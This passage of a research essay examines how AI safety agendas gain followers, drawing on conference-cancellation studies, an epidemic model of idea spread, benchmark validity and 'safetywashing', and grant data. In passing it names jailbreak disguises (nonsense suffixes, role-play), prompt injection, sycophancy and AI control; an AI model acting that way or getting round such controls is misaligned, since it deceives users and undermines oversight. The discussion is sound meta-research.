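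Pangram can't reliably separate these two people either. It detects a style of writing, so it may flag a careful researcher who asked a model to improve their English, but it won't flag someone who rewrote an agent's worthless results in their own words. The review process helps somewhat. Papers with a lot of flagged text were accepted much less often, and over 90% of spotlight papers had flags on less than a quarter of their passages.

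But reviewers also use AI to write. In 2026 the detector flagged every passage in 17% of the reviews. The chairs found 24 heavily machine-written papers that had at least one machine-written review and one human review. The machine-written reviews scored these papers 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, but it raises the concern that acceptances may not be a cleaner count than submissions.

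A better measure would be how many people come back. Someone who submits to two editions more than a year apart has probably taken up the subject, whatever software they used. Outsiders can track repeat submissions only for accepted papers, because the names on rejected ones aren't public. To discourage careless work, the chairs have suggested that workshops publish the names on every submission after review, as ICLR already does. This would also make followers much easier to count.

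### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

These counts can't show what would have happened without a workshop. The best evidence on that comes from other sciences, including some that depends on the weather.

In August 2012, with Hurricane Isaac approaching New Orleans, the American Political Science Association called off its annual meeting at less than 48 hours' notice. The programme was already public, so researchers knew exactly who would have met whom. Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm*, used it to estimate how many collaborations the meeting would have produced. Their comparison group was the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, a similar event that took place as usual that April. Writing A for the share of the cancelled association's participants who later wrote a paper with another participant, and M for the same share at the Midwest meeting, the simplest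 estimate is

effect = (A in 2012 − A in 2009–2011) − (M in 2012 − M in 2009–2011)

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the two meetings and anything that affected all political scientists in 2012, and it gives a fall of 1.6 percentage points. When Campos and colleagues then compared individuals with themselves in other years, the fall was 2.4 points from an average of about 15%, or 16% in relative terms. In total, 76 fewer pairs collaborated than expected. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports this as 548 joint papers instead of the 624 the researchers had expected.

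The losses fell on pairs from different institutions, which makes sense because colleagues at the same institution can meet without a conference. The comparison by subject is more relevant to recruitment. The chance of working with someone from the same theme of the programme fell by 2.5 points, about half its usual level. For people from different themes, it fell by 1.2 points, which could easily be random variation. Campos and colleagues conclude that conferences mainly connect people who already work on closely related topics.

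If that is right, conferences gather existing followers more than they win new ones. But the result is less certain than it appears from the headline figure, because some people on the programme were co-authors who may never have planned to travel. Among those who almost certainly would have attended (sole authors, chairs and discussants), collaboration fell more across themes (1.9 points) than within them (1.2 points), which reverses the pattern. Neither fall is statistically significant at the 5% level. The overall loss of collaborations is similar in both groups, so it is reasonable to believe the loss is real, but it is unclear whether it was greater within themes or across them.

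The cancellation had no detectable effect on how many papers people published. Weak evidence suggests that those who missed the meeting found co-authors elsewhere. A meeting can therefore change who works with whom without increasing the number of papers published.

Meetings can also change which papers people notice. De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, followed 29,142 papers from the same two series of meetings. Four years later, papers from the cancelled meeting were about five percentage points less likely to have been cited, which implies that presenting a paper raises its chance of being cited by about 40%. The effect was clearest for authors with little or moderate experience, whose papers seemed to improve through preparation and feedback. Well-known authors seemed to gain citations from people who had attended the same session.

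This is mixed evidence that workshops win followers for an agenda. A workshop can increase citations of the agenda's founding papers by improving them or by making them better known to attendees, and an outsider who measures uptake by citations will count either effect as new followers. Both studies also rest on the same cancelled meeting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

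Selection is hard to rule out without a natural experiment, such as a hurricane cancelling a conference. In economics, papers presented at a major conference are 14.7 percentage points more likely to be published, against a base of 30%, but VoxEU's *Conference presentations and academic publishing* reports that this advantage disappears after accounting for the quality of the paper and the connections and breadth of its authors. Good papers get into both conferences and journals. A list of successful researchers who once attended an alignment workshop would have the same problem, because they might have succeeded anyway.

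### Ninety minutes in a random room

At Harvard Medical School, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues went further and assigned people to rooms at random. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, they required anyone who wanted to apply for a $50,000 medical imaging grant to attend one of three evening meetings, each split across four rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. In each room, half the people stood beside posters describing their ideas for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so the rooms differed only in whom people had met face to face.

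Pairs who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, with their chance rising from 0.16% to 0.28%. Nineteen of these pairs applied together, compared with about eleven expected if sharing a room had no effect, so the result depends on about eight extra pairs. In the basic comparison it is significant at the 10% level, which is fairly weak for a figure people quote so often.

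Common interests mattered here too. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs worked in the same clinical area, compared with nine of the 33 pairs who applied together from different rooms. Four of the same researchers also worked on a longer study, *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021), which followed 15,817 pairs of scientists for six years after a medical symposium. Pairs who met went on to write 1.2 more papers together when their interests partly overlapped. People in the same field were more likely to treat each other as competitors.

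This suggests that workshops most help people who work on related subjects but don't compete. For example, an interpretability researcher would be better matched with someone who studies how neural networks are trained than with a competitor racing to publish the same kind of sparse autoencoder. But everyone in the Harvard experiment had already signed up for a medical imaging grant, and the experiment didn't try to win anyone over to a new subject.

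### Where a workshop enters the mathematics

*The power of a good idea*, by Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, uses a model borrowed from the study of epidemics, in which recruiting people and connecting them are different processes. The paper applies the model to how Feynman diagrams, which physicists draw to organise long calculations in particle physics, spread through the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union after the Second World War.

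The fullest version divides a community of N people into four groups. S is the number who might take up the idea, E the number who have met it and are still learning, I the number who use it, and Z the number of sceptics. In interpretability, E would include a student working through tutorials and I someone who publishes in the area. The groups change over time as follows:

dS/dt = Λ − βSI/N − bSZ/N − μS

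dE/dt = (1 − p)βSI/N + (1 − l)bSZ/N − ρEI/N − εE − μE

dI/dt = pβSI/N + ρEI/N + εE − μI

dZ/dt = lbSZ/N − μZ

New people, such as graduate students, enter the community at rate Λ, and people leave at rate μ. Users of the idea recruit outsiders at rate βSI/N, where β combines how often they meet with how likely a meeting is to succeed. A share p of these recruits become users at once, and the rest become learners. Learners become users on their own at rate ε, or faster through contact with users, at rate ρ. Sceptics win people over in the same way at rate b, except that a share 1 − l of those they reach get curious and become learners.

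A workshop raises β if it attracts outsiders, and ρ if it helps beginners with tutorials or advice on a first project. The equations have no term for users meeting users, so a workshop attended only by people who already work on the agenda adds no followers in this model. It can at most lower μ by giving them a reason to stay.

Lowering μ could matter a great deal. The number of new users that one typical user produces over a career, in a community where the idea is new, is

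R₀ = β(ε + pμ) / (μ(ε + μ))

and the idea spreads if R₀ is above 1. When people rarely leave, this is close to β/μ, so halving the rate of departure does about as much as doubling β. For Feynman diagrams the average estimates of R₀ were 15 in the United States, 25 in the Soviet Union and 65 in Japan, and Bettencourt and colleagues attribute these large values mainly to how long physicists kept using the diagrams. R₀ doesn't contain ρ at all. A workshop for beginners can speed up the growth of an agenda, but it can't rescue one that was going to die out.

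A one-day workshop also adds little contact by itself. If an outsider is twenty times as likely to talk to an interpretability researcher on that day as on any other, their average rate of contact over the year rises by only about 5%. To increase contact much more, the workshop has to start conversations that continue afterwards.

The history of Feynman diagrams fits the emphasis on personal contact. Bettencourt and colleagues know of only one case in which physicists learned the diagrams well enough from texts alone. Soviet physicists caught up in using them only after 1955, when longer visits between Soviet and Western physicists became possible. More than 80% of early users in each country were students or postdocs, because older physicists mostly kept their old methods. Organizers who want followers for an agenda should perhaps worry less about famous speakers and more about whether students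 can afford to come. NeurIPS gives workshops some free registrations but no money for speakers' travel.

The numerical estimates deserve less trust. Bettencourt and colleagues fitted twelve quantities to six or eight years of data per country. They allowed ρ to go up to 12 a year, and the best American fit was 11.9, so the limit probably constrained the estimate. A workshop for beginners would change ρ. The model fitted the data equally well whether users or sceptics had the larger R₀, and they chose the users because they already knew the outcome. Someone studying a six-year-old alignment agenda would not yet know its outcome and could not choose this way.

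In slides for a talk of the same title, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues ask whether funders should put resources into students, meetings or individual researchers. The model can frame this question because students add to Λ, meetings add to β and ρ, and secure jobs reduce μ. Answering it would require estimates of all four parameters for alignment, and none exist.

### What carries over to alignment

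The finding most likely to hold for alignment is that meetings help researchers find collaborators outside their own institution. Alignment researchers are scattered across companies, universities and small non-profits, and independent researchers have no shared workplace where they can meet people. But alignment researchers already talk on forums and share code within days, so a meeting may add less than it did for political scientists in 2012. A one-day workshop also offers far fewer chances to meet people than a four-day conference with about 3,000 presenters.

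It is much less clear that workshops win people over to a new agenda, because none of these studies measured it. They counted joint papers, grant applications and citations among people already in the field. The evidence lacks a comparison between outsiders who attended an alignment workshop and similar outsiders who didn't, tracking whether they later worked on the subject.

The virtual posters of 2026 seem to allow a partial test. Researchers whose papers narrowly earned a place in the room could be compared with those whose papers narrowly missed one, using the public record of what both groups publish over the next two years. But to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 2.4 points that Campos and colleagues found, a study would need about 3,500 people in each group, and the room in Seoul held about 200 posters. Researchers would have to pool dozens of workshops,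 most of them on subjects other than alignment, or hope that the effect on a newcomer's choice of topic is several times larger than the effect on a political scientist's choice of co-author.

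## What changes when an agenda gets a benchmark?

A benchmark shows newcomers to an agenda what a useful result would look like, which a workshop introducing the agenda doesn't do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts a public leaderboard as part of a benchmark, along with the tasks and the scoring rule. The leaderboard shows newcomers which results they have to beat. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) recounts how government funders brought benchmarks into machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when they wanted to know what their grants had produced.

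A shared score lets people work together without agreeing on a definition. Two researchers who disagree about what fairness is can both try to raise a model's score on the same bias test. Koch and colleagues add that rich institutions pay for collecting the data, so newcomers don't have to, and that a single measure lets the field skip some slower ways of judging work, such as peer review and theoretical argument. Reviewers can compare a new method with an old one by looking at a table.

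Once an agenda has a benchmark, companies can publish a number, as OpenAI did with its monitorability evaluations. Outsiders can also test the agenda's ideas, as VITAL did with the Roadmap's three definitions of pluralism. Contests serve a similar purpose in cooperative AI.

The cost is that people can start working on the score instead of the problem.

### A score that improves while the property gets worse

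Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes two ways to check it with data. A test's scores should agree with scores from other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and agree less with scores from tests of different things (discriminant validity).

Suppose a developer wants a model to be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The developer uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the model's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The old model gets 60% of questions right and always says it is 60% sure, so it is perfectly calibrated. The new model gets 90% right but always says it is 80% sure.

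Old model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

New model: 0.9 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.10

The Brier score has improved by more than half, although calibration has got worse. This happens because the score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The score works well for comparing two calibration methods on one model, where accuracy barely changes, but badly for comparing different models.

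Real models show the same pattern. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.96 between language models' rankings by Brier score and by accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was 0.20 for a measure that keeps only the calibration term of the Brier score.

### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues wanted to know how many safety benchmarks have this problem. They took 26 chat models and 12 standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and put all the tests on a common scale. They then computed the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

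capability of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is the model's standardised score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the models.

Next, Ren and colleagues adjusted every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score and with the computing power used in training. A correlation of 1 means that the two measures rank the models in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. They called any correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

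| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
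| GCG attacks | Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track general capability. A company could train a bigger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and announce progress on safety. They call this safetywashing, and they think it also happens when famous safety researchers' work counts as safety work by default and when applicants present capability research as safety research to get a grant. They recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that researchers concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve.

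The figure of one half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA is a hard science exam meant to be useful in experiments on oversight, which test whether a weaker overseer can get true answers from a stronger model. These experiments don't measure the stronger model's own exam score. Counting GPQA as a safety benchmark therefore makes the problem look more common than it is, but the criticism is fair when someone reports a GPQA score as progress on oversight.

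Ren and colleagues also concluded that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, because verbal arguments about which problems are distinct from capability predicted the correlations poorly. Their evidence is weak because one co-author wrote the arguments on both sides, under headings that called them dubious, and nobody compared the results with predictions theorists had made beforehand.

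### Replies and later tests

Adamk, Ren and colleagues summarized their paper in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), and two commenters found weaknesses in the method. One pointed out that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so a correlation may only reflect that both increased over time. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received extra safety work. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations depend on the models chosen and don't show an intrinsic or causal link.

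The other commenter objected that a correlation doesn't show how much a score changes. If the best model beats the worst by one point, no company will advertise the gain, even if the ranking closely follows capability. Here too adamk largely agreed.

A bigger difficulty is that a high correlation has two possible explanations. The property may improve with capability, in which case safety researchers can leave it alone, or the benchmark may not measure the property, in which case they should build a better one. A footnote in the summary acknowledges this, but the advice to work on uncorrelated problems is only safe under the first explanation. TruthfulQA scores, for example, correlate strongly with capability, while a later honesty benchmark, MASK, showed no correlation with it, as *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) notes. A researcher who gave up on honesty because of the TruthfulQA result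 would have abandoned a problem that scale had not solved.

The largest follow-up partly confirms the original finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks, dropping those that barely separated the models or depended too much on answer format. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other benchmarks with the same label, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship with capability was negative. The main results held for models released before and after October 2024.

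Later work has also revised Ren and colleagues' findings. They had found that bias benchmarks were generally not prone to safetywashing, except for one part of a test called BBQ. Desai and colleagues then found that BBQ's accuracy score is more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might one that reasons badly. This accuracy score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

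Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, and some pairs even ranked models in opposite orders. Whether an AI judge graded the answers predicted how similar two benchmarks' rankings were, and once they took that into account, a shared label no longer helped predict the similarity. They don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated properties. But a newcomer who improves a model's score on one bias benchmark can't assume that its scores on others will improve too.

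*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar mismatch between what benchmarks are called and what they measure. Across 134 models, eight safety benchmarks reduced to three underlying abilities. One was strictness about refusing requests, with tests of harmful compliance at one end and a test of excessive refusal at the other. *Pressure Reveals Character*, by contrast, found that its 37 alignment behaviours shared a general factor. It tested them all within one framework, so the common format may partly explain the shared factor.

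Agent-safety benchmarks, which test models that use tools or models that judge the behaviour of tool-using models, have an even simpler problem. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.690 on F1, the benchmark's headline measure, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe and F1 gives no direct credit for labelling safe ones correctly. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

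Wang and colleagues also show how easily small samples mislead. They found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Ren and colleagues' 26 models are still a small sample. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.82 across 26 models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.92, while the interval for a correlation of 0.33 is roughly −0.06 to 0.64. The high correlations in the table are therefore fairly secure, but some of the benchmarks that look independent of capability may not be. The intervals should be wider than these because several models came from the same families.

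Holding the model fixed avoids much of this trouble, since a better score then can't come from a bigger model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last once a score becomes popular. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) adds a stricter safeguard. For each failure, it has AI agents try to improve scores on three to five benchmarks from different sources. For jailbreaks, the benchmarks disguise harmful requests with a nonsense suffix, a role-play character or a rewording. Another benchmark, which the agents never see, tests whether the improvement generalises, and separate tests check that the model hasn't become less capable.

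AI agents make a benchmark more valuable to an agenda, because they can do much more work on a problem with a trustworthy score than on one where somebody still has to decide what counts as success.

### Concentration on a few datasets

Researchers have reason to keep using an established benchmark even if a better one exists, because reviewers recognise it. Koch and colleagues measured the resulting concentration in dataset use with data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. For each of 133 tasks, such as face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

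By 2020, the median concentration of dataset use across tasks was 0.60, the value for a task whose four datasets were used 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. After adjusting for the size and age of tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.11 since 2015. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

Researchers kept making new datasets, but others often ignored them. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets were made for that task, yet 57.8% of dataset use involved data borrowed from another task. So building a benchmark for a new agenda doesn't guarantee that anyone will switch to it. Language researchers borrowed much less, at 27.4%, and the trend toward concentration was weaker in their field. Alignment researchers now work mostly on language models, so the overall figures may overstate the problem for them.

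In later work with Peterson, Koch argued that benchmarking produces a scientific monoculture. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes their view that the safest choice becomes "incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". Koch and Peterson partly blame narrow benchmarks for the rapid decline of older approaches, such as support vector machines, around 2014, though the effect of benchmarks is hard to separate from the fact that deep learning worked better.

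The more recent *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 safety benchmark papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and hallucination with 382 other papers on the same subjects. The benchmark papers had more stars on GitHub, where programmers share and bookmark code, but not significantly more citations. This counts against the idea that publishing a benchmark reliably brings academic followers, although the comparison papers came from curated lists and were probably more prominent than average.

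Among the benchmarks, citations per day had a correlation of 0.71 with the h-index of the most prominent author. The h-index measures how many well-cited papers someone has, and one popular paper can raise it by at most one, so the benchmark's own success can't explain the correlation. Chu and colleagues found no link between prominence and the quality of the code, which is some evidence against the idea that prominent people make better benchmarks. Benchmarks with working code had more citations than those with no code available. Only 39% of the benchmark papers supplied code that ran without changes. This also weakens the case for a shared score, because two groups that repair the code differently may no longer be running the same test.

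### Before and after an interpretability benchmark

If benchmarks bring followers, an agenda should grow faster after it gets one. Mechanistic interpretability offers a rough test, because *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark for the agenda's methods in April 2025. One track scores how well a method finds the parts of a model, and the connections between them, that matter for a task. The other scores how well a method finds where a model represents a particular quantity. To test this, a tester changes that representation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

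The yearly counts in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* give these growth factors, each relative to the year before.

| arXiv papers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability query | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Deduplicated safety corpus | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The benchmark came after interpretability had already grown. The query matched 566 papers from 2020 to 2024, and growth had been accelerating for two years before Mueller and colleagues published. They also needed an existing set of competing methods to compare.

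It is much less clear whether the benchmark added to that growth. If interpretability had grown at the same rate as the whole corpus in 2025, its count would have risen from 257 papers to about 447. It reached 657, which is 210 more. MIB could have affected only papers from the last eight months of the year, and the second interpretability workshop may account for some of the extra papers. Counting how many of the 657 papers report an MIB score would give a rough upper limit on the benchmark's direct effect.

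MIB's influence on what people worked on is easier to see. A 2025 competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB and its leaderboard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants improved circuit-finding by combining methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Koch and Peterson would expect this kind of incremental work. But Mueller and colleagues had found that features from the popular sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw neurons. A result like that can persuade researchers to change methods without changing the number of interpretability papers.

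## Does money come before followers or after them?

A benchmark gives newcomers a target, but someone has to pay them while they work toward it. If grants create followers, an agenda's money should arrive before most of its papers, whereas the papers should come first if funders wait until an agenda looks promising. Which came first for any one agenda depends heavily on whose money one counts.

### Where the grants went

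The genealogy dataset has the widest collection of grant figures. Its compiler found 79 AI safety grants, worth $763.6 million in total, that each had a stated sum, funder and year. The largest part, $326.1 million, went to field-building, which includes fellowships, funds that make smaller grants, and the launch of Britain's AISI. Evaluations, mostly tests for dangerous capabilities, received $96.7 million, and interpretability about $1.04 million.

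About a third of the total is money that governments said they would spend, and researchers may have received a different amount. This third consists of £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI, the multi-year budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, and £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA.

Even one funder's grants are hard to add up. Transformer, in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, counted around $12 million from Open Philanthropy for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The genealogy's compiler counts about $28 million for technical safety that year, and Open Philanthropy itself has given a figure of about $50 million. They presumably define the subject differently.

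Governments account for $339 million of the itemised total, nearly all of it from 2023 or later. Before then, private donors supplied almost everything. The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may be true of yearly funding, but private donors gave more over the whole period, about $415 million.

Grant records suggest, but do not clearly show, that money for evaluations followed the agenda. ARC Evals, a non-profit group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, began work in 2022, and the compiler found no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024. Nearly all of the $96.7 million then came in two years. However, 58% of that sum is the Canadian and Australian budgets, which fund whole institutes and not only their tests. ARC Evals also presumably paid its staff in 2022, so some money came earlier under another heading.

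Much of the increase in funding for AI governance, the study of rules and institutions for AI, came well before ChatGPT, although the compiler links the increase to ChatGPT. The compiler reports that yearly funding rose 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The compiler also lists a five-year, $55 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2019 to found a policy centre at Georgetown University. That grant alone averages $11 million a year. This early funding supports the compiler's other claim, that governance money came before governance papers.

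### The factor of 37

The compiler's most striking result is that scientific attention to interpretability runs about 37 times ahead of its funding. The calculation compares papers per dollar:

ratio = (interpretability papers ÷ interpretability grants) ÷ (all papers ÷ all grants)

The interpretability query matched 1,223 papers from 2020 to 2025. Dividing $1.04 million among them gives about $850 a paper. A ratio of 37 implies roughly $31,000 a paper for the field as a whole. Hardly any research group can produce a paper for $850, so nearly all of this work must have had other funding.

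AI companies paid for some of the interpretability research. Interpretability would need about $37 million more to reach the field's average. A company employing 20 interpretability researchers at a total cost of $500,000 each a year would spend that in under four years, and Anthropic's team had been publishing for about four years by the end of 2025. Universities also paid for some, through doctoral stipends and professors' salaries that no safety funder would record.

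Including venture capital removes the gap. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million in 2025. Adding that to interpretability's total, and all five venture rounds in the dataset ($268.5 million) to the field's total, lowers the ratio from 37 to between about 1.0 and 1.3, depending on whether the average includes field-building. A single investment can therefore determine the result, but the lower ratio isn't a better estimate of the true one, because investors also fund products and sales.

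General grants are harder to match to a particular agenda. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million for general support, and three years later OpenAI employees published the first Circuits article. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether any of that money funded their work. Some of the $326.1 million for field-building must also have paid to train people who later worked on interpretability.

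Counting company salaries for every agenda would also raise the field's average, so the true ratio could be well above 1 or below it. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that funders made very few grants labelled as interpretability and the agenda grew anyway.

The ratio also can't show whether money or followers came first, because it divides totals for the whole period. An agenda that got all its money in the first year would have the same ratio as one that got it all in the last. The dates are more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic were paying for interpretability research by 2021, before most of its followers arrived. The largest identifiable sum from outside, Goodfire's $50 million, came in 2025, when the agenda already had its own workshop.

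### An endowment for cooperative AI

Cooperative AI had its own large fund much earlier in its development. In June 2020, researchers planning a workshop on the subject began sending a statement of its aims to possible co-organisers. They published the statement that September, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) reprints it as an appendix. The workshop took place at NeurIPS in December, the month the paper appeared.

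The paper, whose lead author was Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, organised the agenda around what agents need to cooperate: understanding of one another, communication, credible commitments, and institutions that support cooperation. For example, two companies' AI agents negotiating a contract may both do worse if neither can make a promise the other believes.

On 4 May 2021, five months after the workshop, Dafoe and colleagues announced the Cooperative AI Foundation in a *Nature* commentary. The foundation had a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit that, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* page, is now called Macroscopic Ventures. The commitment is about fourteen times what the genealogy's compiler found for interpretability over the whole period. The $763.6 million does not include it. The grants that the compiler lists by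 funder add up to that total, and the Swiss funder is not among them.

The funder backed a small group of well-placed people before the agenda had many followers. An early page from the Cooperative AI Foundation named Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as prospective trustees. In Frickel and Gross's terms, the agenda acquired high-status champions and resources at almost the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The funder may also have been interested before the workshop, since the public dates show only when it announced the money, not when discussions began.

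The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon under the game theorist Vincent Conitzer, according to the foundation's *Announcements*. The Swiss funder promised the laboratory another $3 million directly. The laboratory was meant to develop game theory suited to advanced AI agents, and it began recruiting a postdoctoral researcher and doctoral students. Paying to hire researchers is the most direct way for money to create followers, although Conitzer was already established in a closely related subject.

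Some later grants went to people further from machine learning. The foundation gave its first early-career grant to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop measures of how well AI systems can coerce others. It gave $213,707 to a Harvard project on negotiation in humanitarian crises. It also offers doctoral fellowships and has supported newcomers through two outside programmes, PIBBSS and MATS.

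### Two contests

Contests are a cheaper way to reach newcomers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* describes one that the foundation ran at NeurIPS in 2023 with Google DeepMind and MIT. Contestants trained agents for Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds where agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. For instance, an agent sharing a fishery can gain by taking more fish, but all the agents lose if everyone does.

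More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part, according to the organisers' report, *Melting Pot Contest*. They included both newcomers to the area and people with a strong background in it. Several entries beat the established baselines.

The second contest, at NeurIPS in 2024, used language models in Concordia, software that creates open-ended text worlds similar to tabletop role-playing games. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, the organisers say their main aim was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models, and their secondary aim was to find better designs for agents. Contestants received $33,000 in computing support, about a fifteenth of the foundation's grant to Carnegie Mellon.

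Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) analysed the contest results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They found that the agents were still far from cooperating reliably in unfamiliar situations, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. They also credit more than 40 contestants by name for notable contributions. One of them, Peter Stone, had given comments on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in 2020, so the contest drew at least one person who already knew the agenda well.

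Entering a contest is a much weaker commitment than taking a job in a laboratory. The organisers' participation figures for the Melting Pot contest do not show how many entrants stayed with the subject. If one in twenty did, the contest gained about 30 followers, which would be an excellent return, but all of them may have gone back to their previous work.

By 2026 the foundation was attracting money from other funders. In June it opened a call for proposals worth up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, supported by Google's charitable arm. Researchers could apply for grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million to study the risks of many AI agents that belong to different owners. The call covered test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, the systems agents use to establish identity and reputation, and ways to oversee whole populations of agents.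 The partners expected to announce the awards that autumn.

The original endowment may have helped attract this second wave of money, because the foundation maintained an organisation, a network and a list of problems until larger funders became interested. But commercial agents had also become common by then, and the call cites early signs of agents from different owners interacting as a reason to act. Google DeepMind might have paid for such research anyway, through some other organisation.

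### How a call steers research

In a call for proposals, a funder names a subject and sets aside money for it. The funder can influence what researchers do by describing the subject, choosing among applicants, and sometimes helping them revise their plans.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Its call, also titled *The Alignment Project*, had two priority questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, which is the central problem of AI control, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions in the first place. AISI explicitly welcomed applicants who had never considered the topic.

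In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff shortlisted 101 after judging each proposal's relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team. They then worked with those applicants on their plans, their budgets and how the research was supposed to reduce risk. Outside experts and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

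By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The total works out to about £450,000 per project. The winning projects were in eight countries.

AISI funded about one application in thirteen. The winners came from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other subjects. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, for example, received money to test whether a particular training algorithm makes a model's behaviour easier to predict. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of rules and incentives to study how to control AI systems.

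In both cases the researchers brought methods from their earlier work. Silverstein had already helped develop the training algorithm, and Bergemann and Morris brought tools from their branch of economics. A call like this can draw established researchers into alignment without requiring them to learn entirely new methods. It may also attract people who only relabel their existing research for the length of the grant. It will take several years of publications to tell the two groups apart.

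A funder's plans can also change quickly. In February 2026 AISI promised to open another round of the Alignment Project that summer. By August, it had posted a notice on the project's page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it still expected to offer other academic grants.

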